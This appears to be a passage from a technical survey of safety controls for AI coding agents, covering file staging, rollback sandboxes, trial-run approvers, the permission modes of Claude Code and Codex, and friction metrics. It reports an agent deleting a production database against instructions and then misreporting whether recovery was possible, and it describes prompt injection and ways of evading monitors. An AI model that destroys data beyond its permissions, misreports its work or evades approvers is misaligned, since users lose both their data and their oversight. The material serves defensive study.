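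A snapshot avoids that problem by covering everything in a directory or on a disk. Copying it all each time would be slow, so file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS use copy-on-write. At first, the snapshot and the live files share data. When a program changes a block of data, the file system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot. A snapshot of a large project therefore takes little time and uses extra space only as the files change.

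Restoring a snapshot can delete the user's own work. If the user wrote a letter while the agent was working, returning the whole disk to its earlier state deletes the letter along with the agent's mistakes. Btrfs and ZFS snapshots also work only on disks in those formats, so a user whose disk has another format would have to move their files first.

### Staging changes in YoloFS

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. If the agent deletes `notes.txt`, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of created, changed, deleted and renamed files. Only the user, not the agent, can commit or discard the changes.

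YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so one bad command doesn't require discarding the whole session. It shows the agent which files each command changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes so the user can still find out what went wrong.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files before a command opens them. Suppose the agent builds a project that depends on a malicious library, and during the build the library tries to read the user's SSH key and alter the shell profile. By default, YoloFS pauses the attempt to read the key and asks the user, but allows the profile change in the staged copy only. The user's answer applies to the key file whichever program tries to open it, unlike a rule that matches the text of a command.

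The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a build script or a code formatter, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, the agent detected and reversed the damage in 8.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the changes. One script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. The real files were still safe because nobody had committed the changes. But no person took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a user would have noticed the deletion in the final review. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much harder to spot in a list of several hundred changes. Users may approve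 such a list as carelessly as they approve prompts.

Staging reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. Codex also needed 0.4, because its sandbox already lets it change project files without asking. YoloFS added little delay. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

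### Rolling back running programs

After a file is restored, running programs may still hold data from the version it replaced. Suppose an agent edits `prices.csv` and loads it into a Python session. If the user then restores the original file, the session still holds the edited prices and may write them back later.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and program memory together. It exploits how little usually changes between steps. In the paper's programming tasks, an average step altered about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current version and writes later changes to a new layer on top. To save the memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the program. A rollback removes the newer file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

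DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a state and an average of 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. Saving adds no noticeable delay because it happens while the agent waits for the model's next answer. On the same work, E2B, a sandbox that saves the state of a virtual machine, took about 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore. Restoring a state by copying the original files back and repeating the agent's earlier commands took 14.2 seconds.

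Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for software that explores many possible solutions and for training models, not for protecting users. Their test runs returned to an earlier state about 28 times each, and saving and restoring took 41.5% of E2B's running time. A developer who needs one rollback a week would hardly notice the difference between two milliseconds and half a second. Speed matters more if the harness saves the state before every command, but even a one-second pause is short compared with the time it takes to answer a prompt. For most users, slow rollbacks are therefore less of a problem than the actions DeltaBox can't undo, such as a sent email or a change to a database on another company's server.

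### The Replit data loss

A rollback is useful only if the user knows it exists. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service in which an agent builds and runs applications. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said the agent deleted a database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) adds that the database was live, that code changes were frozen at the time, and that Lemkin accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

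The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already said that a rollback included database changes. The false information came from the agent, and Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that Lemkin got his data back only because he ignored the agent's advice. A user who trusted the agent could have given up, or started rebuilding the database and made recovery harder.

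Agents other than Replit's have also given false accounts of this kind. In the file misuse cases where researchers knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. In one case, it made up recovery steps. A restore function therefore needs a control that users can find and operate without the agent, and a plain description of what the function covers.

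Replit's rollback returns an application to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything that changed afterwards, including the user's own edits. If customers had placed orders since the checkpoint, restoring a live database to that point would remove those orders too.

After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code, improvements to the rollback system, and automatic separation of development databases from production ones. The separation probably matters most, since an agent that can reach only a development database can't delete the production one.

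### Dry-run commands

Many programs can show what they would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that Git would delete. In the branch-cleaning incident, adding `--dry-run` to the push command would have listed the branches it was about to remove from the server, and the user could have recognized a colleague's branch among them.

Patil and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, also offer dry runs, which can check whether a request would succeed without changing anything. They suggest that more services should offer dry runs and show the state that would result, so that the user can approve an outcome instead of a command.

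A dry run is available only if the program's developer wrote one. `rm`, the standard Linux command for deleting files, doesn't have one, and neither do most projects' own scripts. Some dry runs also omit information the user needs. `make -n clean` prints the commands that a project's cleanup step would run, but if one of them is `./tidy.sh`, the user still has to read that script. A malicious program could also list a harmless action in its dry run and then carry out a different one.

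### A trial run in Caper

Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, runs the command in a container and records what happens, so it doesn't depend on the program to describe its own effects. It then asks a second model whether to keep the result.

The researchers illustrate the need for this with two workspaces. In both, the user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file called the Makefile defines what `clean` does. In workspace A, `clean` deletes the source code and the Git history, while in workspace B it deletes only the `build` folder. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

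| Step | Workspace A | Workspace B |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Caper saves the state of the container. | Caper saves the state of the container. |
| Traced run | The command deletes `src/` and `.git/`. | The command deletes `build/` and compiles the project again. |
| Effects report | The report lists the lost source code and history. | The report lists the replaced build files. |
| Decision | The approver should block the command. | The approver should allow it. |
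| Result | Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. | Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. |

During the traced run, Caper records the system calls that the command and its child processes make. The container has no network access, so a script's attempt to upload a password fails. Caper also withholds the command's output from the agent until the approver decides. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the state that the trial produced, so the command runs only once.

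A raw record of system calls is too long and repetitive for an approver to use. The typical record in the tests was 62.5 kilobytes, most of it routine activity such as loading libraries. Caper reduces it to a report of about 0.9 kilobytes that lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as `.env`. For small text files, the report shows the lines that changed. It also names the files a process read before it produced output or tried to connect, because the data may have come from them.

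In one test, an agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. Nothing in the command suggested a problem, but the report showed that the script had read `.env` and then tried to contact outside servers. The approver blocked it because a dependency check doesn't need to do either.

The approver receives the report together with the user's request, the conversation and the command. It still has to decide whether the user authorized the effects.

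### Results on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, contains 682 programming tasks in which a reasonable-looking approach causes harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. In some tasks, a file contains planted instructions. In others, the agent is likely to make a mistake, or the user requests something that the project's state makes dangerous.

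The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, is the researchers' own extension of the YoloFS tests. It has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code may be in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, which shows whether an approver can recognize danger or just blocks anything unfamiliar.

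All the systems in the table used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. In the second Caper row, Caper ran inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier.

| System | SABER: harmful outcomes | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harmful outcomes | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
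| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with auto mode because the harness, agent and approving model are the same. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% with auto mode. On YoloFS-Ext, the figures were 6.9% and 62.7%. The much larger gain on YoloFS-Ext is expected because its tasks hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command. The researchers replaced the model behind auto mode's classifier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells.

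In further tests without the effects report, the same approver let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks on YoloFS-Ext end in harm and blocked 61.8% of their harmless twins. When a model predicted each command's effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the approver was given the effects observed in a real run, it blocked only one of the 102 twins. Predicted effects were therefore enough to reduce harm, but the approver needed observed effects to recognize harmless commands.

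The low false-block rate may not carry over to ordinary work. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, compared with 48.6% for auto mode, and the agent safely completed fewer tasks than it did with no approval. Many of those blocks were probably justified, because the tasks contain traps, but SABER has no matching harmless tasks that would show how many were mistakes.

YoloFS-Ext also leaves out some of the hardest decisions. It excludes 39 possible tasks in which a tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because the user had asked for the files to be moved. These tasks resemble the case of the deployment script whose deletion the agent accepted in the original YoloFS test. In the remaining tasks, the tool damages a file unrelated to the request, so an approver that can see the damage has little doubt that the user didn't want it.

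The work is a preprint by the team that built Caper, and each system ran each task only once. The team corrected SABER's scoring after finding that it had counted some harmless actions as harmful. The original scoring gave different harmful-outcome rates (9.0% for Caper, 16.0% for auto mode and 22.9% with no approval) but the same order.

A decision took a median of 3.2 seconds on SABER, about the same as without the effects report. The sandbox added roughly half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. With about ten decisions per task, the user waits perhaps 40 seconds longer in total. The average task cost $0.019, around three times as much as the agent alone, and most of that was spent on the approving model.

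### Why undoing afterwards did worse

YoloFS detects the same file changes as Caper, but it left more than four times as much harm as Caper did on YoloFS-Ext. The main difference is that YoloFS shows the changes to the agent that proposed the command and relies on that agent to recognize its own mistake.

The agent used the undo function to reverse at least one change in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. In Caper, a separate model rather than the agent decides whether to undo changes, and the harness restores the earlier state.

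Timing also matters, because a rollback can't recall a password that a command has already sent. The researchers say this is why YoloFS did slightly worse on SABER than no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Caper also helped agents finish their work. When it blocked a command, it reversed only that command and explained the problem. In one task, `make migrate` was supposed to update a database but also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed. With auto mode, the command ran and deleted the tables permanently.

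However, the comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage. The researchers rebuilt the parts the agent uses and scored the staged files before any person reviewed them. In real use, changes don't reach the user's files until the user commits them, so some of the 36 harmful outcomes might never have become permanent. The rebuilt version also blocked nothing, whereas the original asks before a command reads sensitive files outside the project. The test is good evidence against relying on an agent to correct itself, but it doesn't measure staging followed by careful human review.

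### Deliberate evasion and remote effects

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Malicious software has long been able to detect a test environment and avoid doing harm until it is running outside it. An attacker could also delay the damage, spread it over several commands that look harmless individually, or plant text that ends up in the effects report and misleads the approver. The researchers leave such attacks to future work.

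Caper also checks only shell commands. If an agent uses its editing tool to put harmful code in a script, Caper can detect the effects when a later command runs the script. But if the edit itself does the damage, for example by overwriting a settings file, the harness has to catch it another way.

A trial run can reverse only local changes, which is its most important restriction. If the agent in the branch-cleaning incident had proposed its command under Caper, the container would have blocked the connection to the Git server. The approver would have seen a report of the attempted connection, but not a list of the branches the server would have deleted. The command would also have failed even if the user had wanted those branches deleted.

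A harness can allow some connections without losing this protection. Downloading a library changes only the container, so Caper can still remove it. For uploads and other requests, the researchers suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. This would show the approver what the command tried to send, but not what the real service would have done. Showing that requires the service itself to offer a dry run, a transaction or a delay before deletion.

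## How current coding agents combine these controls

Claude Code and Codex have much the same controls: command rules, a model-based approver, a sandbox, and a mode that skips the checks. They differ in which controls are on by default and in the order the controls apply.

### Default settings

The table shows the defaults for work on the user's machine. The Claude Code column is based on documentation from October and November 2026, mainly Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in May 2026.

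| | Claude Code (Oct.–Nov. 2026) | Codex (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Auto mode | The Auto preset for folders under version control, and read-only mode for others |
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Network access for commands | Open, once a command may run | Off |
| Who answers when an action needs approval | The classifier | The user |
| Way back from a bad edit | A checkpoint for each prompt | The project's version control |
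| Bypass mode | `bypassPermissions`, or the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` |

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to approve actions, and new users get it without a sandbox. Codex's Auto preset, despite the similar name, gives new users a sandbox but no approving model, so they still decide about anything outside the sandbox themselves.

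### Claude Code: rules, then the classifier

In auto mode, the harness checks each action in a fixed order, and the first check that applies determines how the action is handled. It starts with the user's deny, ask and allow rules, except very broad allow rules, which auto mode suspends. It then allows read-only actions and edits to project files, and sends almost everything else to the classifier. If the user has turned on the sandbox, the operating system also limits what an approved command can access.

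The classifier checks edits to files that control other programs, even if an allow rule covers those edits. These files include the user's shell profile and `.npmrc`, which configures the package manager npm. The first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the project, the user gets a prompt and can block all such reads from then on.

The harness separately checks for `rm` commands that would delete the home directory, the project directory or another critical location. In a terminal, it prompts the user and waits two minutes for a response. If there is none, it blocks the command and sends the agent instructions for what to do instead, so an unattended session can continue. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind immediately. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

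### Codex: the sandbox, then a reviewer

OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox and requires approval only when a command has to go beyond it. Users can write rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular commands outside the sandbox. Other approval requests go to the user, or to Auto-review if the user has turned it on.

Auto-review grades each request by risk. Under OpenAI's default policy, low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead unless another part of the policy forbids them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user, and Auto-review blocks critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Claude Code likewise blocks an action if its classifier doesn't return a verdict.

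The local sandbox can't contain the effects of a call to an outside service, such as a calendar or a customer database. Codex can therefore require approval for calls to connected tools labeled as having side effects, and it always requires approval for tools labeled destructive. These labels come from the tool, so a destructive tool that lacks the right label might not trigger the check.

If Auto-review receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. For example, a team whose builds write to a neighboring folder could add only that folder to the writable area. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI likewise adds known development directories to the sandbox automatically for its own staff.

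### Four requests through both systems

Suppose an agent edits a source file, runs the project's tests, installs the project's libraries and pushes to a branch the whole team uses. The user has written no rules and hasn't changed the defaults.

| Request | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `src/api.py` | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| `npm test` | The classifier reviews it, and it then runs with the user's full access. | Runs in the sandbox without review |
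| `npm install` | The classifier reviews it and normally allows libraries that the project declares. | Needs the network, so the user decides |
| `git push origin main` | The classifier reviews it and normally allows it. | Needs the network, so the user decides |

Both products treat the edit the same way because the agent's job is to change the project's source files. If the edit turns out badly, a Claude Code user can return to a checkpoint, although the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that checkpoints leave out most edits by subagents.

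Both products run the tests without a prompt. In Claude Code, the tests can read and change anything the user can, and contact any server. A narrow allow rule for `npm test` would also skip the classifier. In Codex, the tests can change files only in the workspace, and any test that needs the internet fails unless someone approves an exception.

By default, Claude Code's classifier lets the agent install libraries that the project already lists, but it blocks commands that download a script and immediately run it. It also blocks installations that bypass a company's internal package registry, if the classifier's input mentions that registry. If the user has turned on the sandbox, the classifier must also approve the servers that the installation needs, even if an allow rule covers the command.

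The two agents differ most in how they handle the push. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier allows an ordinary push to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including the main one. It still checks the pushed content for secrets, blocks force-pushes, and judges branches with names such as `production` separately. If it finds no problem, the change reaches the team's shared branch without a prompt. In Codex, the user has to approve the push because it leaves the sandbox. With Auto-review turned on, the reviewer would decide on both the installation and the push instead of the user.

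If a Claude Code user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when the harness condenses earlier messages in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. A user who wants to approve each push can instead write an ask rule, which prompts even in auto mode.

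To approve an action the classifier has blocked, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, the user has to name the branch as well as say "you can force-push", and the approval normally covers only one push. This rule addresses the classifier mistake Anthropic found most often, which was interpreting a casual remark too broadly. Anthropic hasn't reported whether the stricter rule has reduced these mistakes.

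### What each order of checking misses

Codex applies its sandbox before any review, so harmful commands that stay inside the workspace can run unreviewed. Suppose the agent runs out of disk space and deletes `data/`, a folder of measurements that Git doesn't track. The folder is in the workspace, so the command can run inside the sandbox without the user or Auto-review checking it first. Claude Code's classifier should block the deletion, because its default rules cover files that existed before the session and can't be recovered.

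Claude Code's order depends on the classifier recognizing the danger. Suppose `npm test` runs a malicious library that reads the user's SSH key and uploads it. The command looks like any other test run, so the classifier may well approve it, and with the sandbox off nothing else restricts the library. In Codex, the library could still read the key, but the upload would fail because the sandbox has no network access.

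A Claude Code user can turn on the sandbox to get both kinds of protection, but this can also remove a check. In the sandbox's usual auto-allow setting, the harness approves most commands because the sandbox contains them, so they may not go to the classifier. The deletion of `data/` could then run without review, as it would in Codex. Commands that ask for network access still go to the classifier, and Anthropic lists another exception for sessions in which its servers carry out the review. A user who wants both checks on every command can turn off auto-allow and keep auto mode on. Each command must then pass the usual permission steps before it runs in the sandbox.

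### The change of default in 2026

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for customers on its Team plan, who had to turn it on themselves. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. It stopped charging those customers for the extra processing by auto mode's classifier. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching.

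Auto mode remained optional for large companies on the Enterprise plan, developers who pay through the Claude API, and customers who use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic said it planned to extend the default to all of them in the coming month, but this took longer than planned. On September 23, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the default for these customers. By November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the default on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283.

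David Soldani's handbook reports the same default for version 2.1.322, which he checked on November 12. He based this on Anthropic's documentation, so it confirms what Anthropic publishes but not how every installed copy behaves. Older versions can still start in Manual. Sessions also start in Manual if the model doesn't support auto mode or if the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

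Anthropic has also extended the new default beyond Claude Code. In an update dated October 22, it said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organizations.

Anthropic also changed its advice about isolation. When auto mode launched, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. The September documentation lists no isolation requirement and describes a sandbox or container as an additional layer of defense. The classifier had improved by then, but it still missed some dangerous commands in Anthropic's own tests. On a default installation, most of the commands it missed would run with the user's full access.

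Trębacz and colleagues write that before OpenAI introduced Auto-review, Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access with little oversight. Auto-review gave them a third option, but according to OpenAI's May documentation, Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default.

### Modes with fewer or no checks

The bypass modes in Codex and Claude Code remove different controls. Codex's `--yolo` switches off both the prompts and the sandbox, and also lets the search tool fetch live pages instead of stored ones. Claude Code's bypass mode skips the classifier and most prompts, but leaves the sandbox on if the user has enabled it. Its deny and ask rules still apply, and so does the check on deleting critical directories. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn off the deletion check with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic recommends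 bypass mode only in containers and virtual machines where the agent can't damage the user's own system.

Codex also lets users turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. Any action the sandbox forbids then fails, and the agent has to continue without it. This is much safer than `--yolo` for someone who wants fewer interruptions. Claude Code's nearest equivalent is `dontAsk` mode, which refuses every action that would otherwise cause a prompt. It suits a fixed task whose commands the user can list in advance.

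A session can also change mode when the user answers a prompt. When a user accepts a plan in Claude Code's planning mode, one option switches the session to auto mode and another keeps manual approval of edits. If the user started the session with bypass mode available, the first option switches to bypass mode instead. Accepting a plan in such a session can therefore remove most of the checks on later actions. According to the handbook, subagents inherit bypass mode from the session that started them and can't choose a stricter mode.

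Claude Code is more restrictive when a script runs it without a user interface. Since version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual mode unless the script chooses another, and the harness refuses any action that would need approval. A script can select auto mode, but nobody may be available to respond if the classifier keeps blocking actions. Anthropic originally ended such runs after repeated blocks, but according to its current documentation, they now continue without the blocked actions.

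### What a repository can change

Claude Code reads settings from the user's home directory, the project and the organization. Project settings let a team share one set of rules, but the person who wrote them may not be the person whose computer is at risk. If a downloaded project could switch on bypass mode, its author could also add an instruction file that tells the agent to upload the user's passwords, and no check would stop it. The agent can also edit files in the project, so a successful prompt injection could loosen the rules for the next session.

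The table shows who can change some of Claude Code's main settings. The sandbox entries apply when no administrator has locked them.

| Setting | User | Repository | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in bypass mode | Yes | No, the session starts in Manual | Yes, and it can forbid the mode |
| Start in auto mode | Yes | No, the harness ignores the value | Yes, and it can forbid the mode |
| Start in another mode | Yes | Yes, in a terminal | Yes |
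| Add a deny rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exempt a command from the sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn off the sandbox's file limits | Yes | No | Yes |

Most restrictions on repositories prevent them from giving the agent more freedom. A repository can add a deny rule, because a bad rule can at worst block useful work. However, it can also select the mode that accepts edits automatically, which approves `rm` and several other file commands inside the project. This gives the agent more freedom than a user who chose Manual intended, though the damage it permits is limited to the project and any other folders the user has added.

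Under the documented rules, a project can put a user who prefers Manual into auto mode. If a project's settings select auto mode, the harness ignores that choice and uses the built-in default, which is now auto mode, instead of the user's own setting. This was a cautious rule when the built-in default was Manual. The user can avoid the problem by choosing Manual on the command line when starting the session, because that choice takes precedence. The VS Code extension doesn't have this problem because it ignores the project's setting when choosing the starting mode.

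Anthropic has already closed a similar gap in the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override a user's ban on the agent retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. The user's ban now takes precedence. Commands that a project exempts from the sandbox still go through the usual permission checks, and in auto mode the classifier reviews most of them.

A repository can also influence the classifier without changing any settings. The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and `CLAUDE.md`, an instruction file that many projects contain. This helps if the file explains which servers belong to the team, but it also lets the author of a downloaded project send text to the model that approves the agent's actions. Anthropic doesn't say how much weight the classifier gives that text compared with the user's messages.

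Codex keeps its own configuration folders read-only. Depending on the setup, it may also start in read-only mode until the user confirms that they trust the directory.

### What an organization can enforce

Organizations can give Claude Code managed settings, which override all other settings, including command-line options. Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A managed default only determines the mode a session starts in, so employees can still change it afterwards. To prevent this, an organization has to disable the unwanted mode. If an organization disables auto mode, recent versions also switch sessions already using it to another mode.

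Managed settings can also require a person to approve one kind of action while the classifier handles the rest. For example, an ask rule for `git push` makes Claude Code prompt before every push written in that form, including in auto and bypass modes. An organization can do the same for individual tools in connected services. The Git server's branch protection still applies and is the stronger control because it also covers pushes that the rule doesn't recognize.

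In Codex, administrators can limit who may review escalations, for example by disallowing Auto-review. They can also replace the part of the reviewer's policy that describes their organization. Users can write their own policy for Auto-review, but the administrator's version takes precedence.

Developers can loosen some managed settings in Claude Code because it normally combines lists from different levels. For example, if a company lists the folders that sandboxed commands may read, a developer can add more unless the company also locks that list. The managed sandbox restricts the agent, but developers can usually still type commands outside it themselves, which gives them no more access than an ordinary terminal would.

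Strict settings can also stop people from working. If a company sets Claude Code to exit when its sandbox isn't available, the program can't start on Windows, where it has no native sandbox. Anthropic suggests applying the setting only to Macs and Linux machines, or moving Windows users to Windows Subsystem for Linux.

A policy file can also contain unnoticed mistakes. The first edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* printed an example company policy with a value that Claude Code doesn't accept, so the policy didn't do what the book claimed. Soldani had checked the book against Anthropic's documentation and corrected the example in the next edition. He advises users to test that their deny rules block the intended files, and a company could test its managed policy the same way before relying on it.

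## Measuring friction against safety

A team can soon tell which coding agent interrupts its developers less, but it's harder to tell which one prevents more harm, because serious harm is rare and may go unnoticed. A useful comparison measures both interruptions and harm on the same kind of work.

### What to count

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Times per task that the agent stops and waits for the user | A rate per action falls if the agent simply takes more actions. |
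| False blocks | Harmless actions that a check stops | People disagree about which actions are harmless. |
| Delay | Time the check takes, plus time the agent waits for an answer | An average hides a few very long waits. |
| Abandoned tasks | Tasks that the agent or the user gives up | Users may stop assigning tasks that failed before. |
| Harm | Harmful outcomes at each level of severity | Nobody counts harm that nobody notices. |
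| Moves to bypass mode | Sessions in which users switch the checks off | Records of prompts leave these sessions out. |

Published figures on interruptions use different denominators. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's model-based approver, which has the same name as OpenAI's, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, but part of that increase could come from users assigning longer tasks. The approval system in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) averaged 0.75 prompts per task on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and between 0.3 and 1.6 depending on the type of work.

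Permission prompts are only some of an agent's interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), when Claude Code stops by itself, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops), and it stops to get approval or confirmation in 11%. Removing permission prompts wouldn't remove the other questions, some of which users may welcome.

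Fewer prompts don't always save much time. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance answered fewer prompts but spent nearly as much time overall. Time also doesn't measure mental effort. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

How long a prompt delays an agent depends on when it appears. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., producing three sets of proposed changes. If it had stopped for approval soon after he left, it would have waited all night for a decision that takes a few seconds.

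A count of false blocks depends on who decides what is harmless. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three language models labeled the same 125 agent actions after being instructed to act as different kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. If a check allowed only those 45, the pragmatic reviewer would count at least 42 false blocks, and the cautious reviewer would count none. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than these models, but a team should have more than one person label its test cases.

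Safety measurements should weight harms by severity, since losing a scratch file is less serious than losing a customer database. Anthropic grades severity from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these grades. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control in all three groups, including the one that let through the most overreach.

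### Three interruptions in 10,000 actions

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Only 3 of the denials led the agent to stop and ask the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. That 240-fold difference is in line with the researchers' broader claim that Codex stops for human approval "roughly 200x less often" with Auto-review. At eight seconds per decision, as in Yan's experiment, 720 prompts would take 96 minutes and three would take 24 seconds.

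Much of this convenience comes from the sandbox, though the 200-fold figure doesn't include its contribution. The sandbox had already cut the number of actions needing a decision from 10,000 to 720, a factor of about 14. Without it, Auto-review would have had far more actions to judge, with more delay and more chances for mistakes.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and how the user has set up the sandbox. The snapshot also measures only friction, and an approver that allowed everything would have reduced the interruptions from three to zero. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, how many of the 7 denials were mistakes, or whether any of the 9,280 sandboxed actions damaged the project.

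### How friction leads users to bypass mode

Many Claude Code users had turned off some or all prompts before auto mode became the default, but Anthropic's figures don't show how often each user did so. The 62% who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" include people who clicked it only once, for a harmless command. A small number of heavy users could account for much of the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode. The share of users with handwritten allow rules for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

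People use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, up from 5%. Usage records can't show whether these users preferred to watch the agent's work or were tired of prompts.

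Interviews and surveys give more direct evidence of fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who accepted the risk of bypass mode to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely.

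If users can switch a check off, its catch rate overstates the protection it gives. Let *d* be the share of dangerous actions the check catches when it is on, and *s* the share of dangerous actions that occur while it is off. The overall catch rate is then

(1 − *s*)·*d*

Suppose a strict check catches 60% of the dangerous actions it reviews, but is so annoying that half of all dangerous actions occur in bypass mode. It catches 30% overall. A more lenient check that catches 40% of the actions it reviews, with only a tenth occurring in bypass mode, catches 36% overall. The real effect of bypass mode is hard to calculate because some bypass sessions run in containers, where the agent can do less damage.

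Frequent approval requests can also make review less effective, even if no one turns it off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum reliability of 20%. When the reviewer had to approve all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a model sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions, that share fell to 42%, even though the model wrongly allowed some dangerous actions without review.

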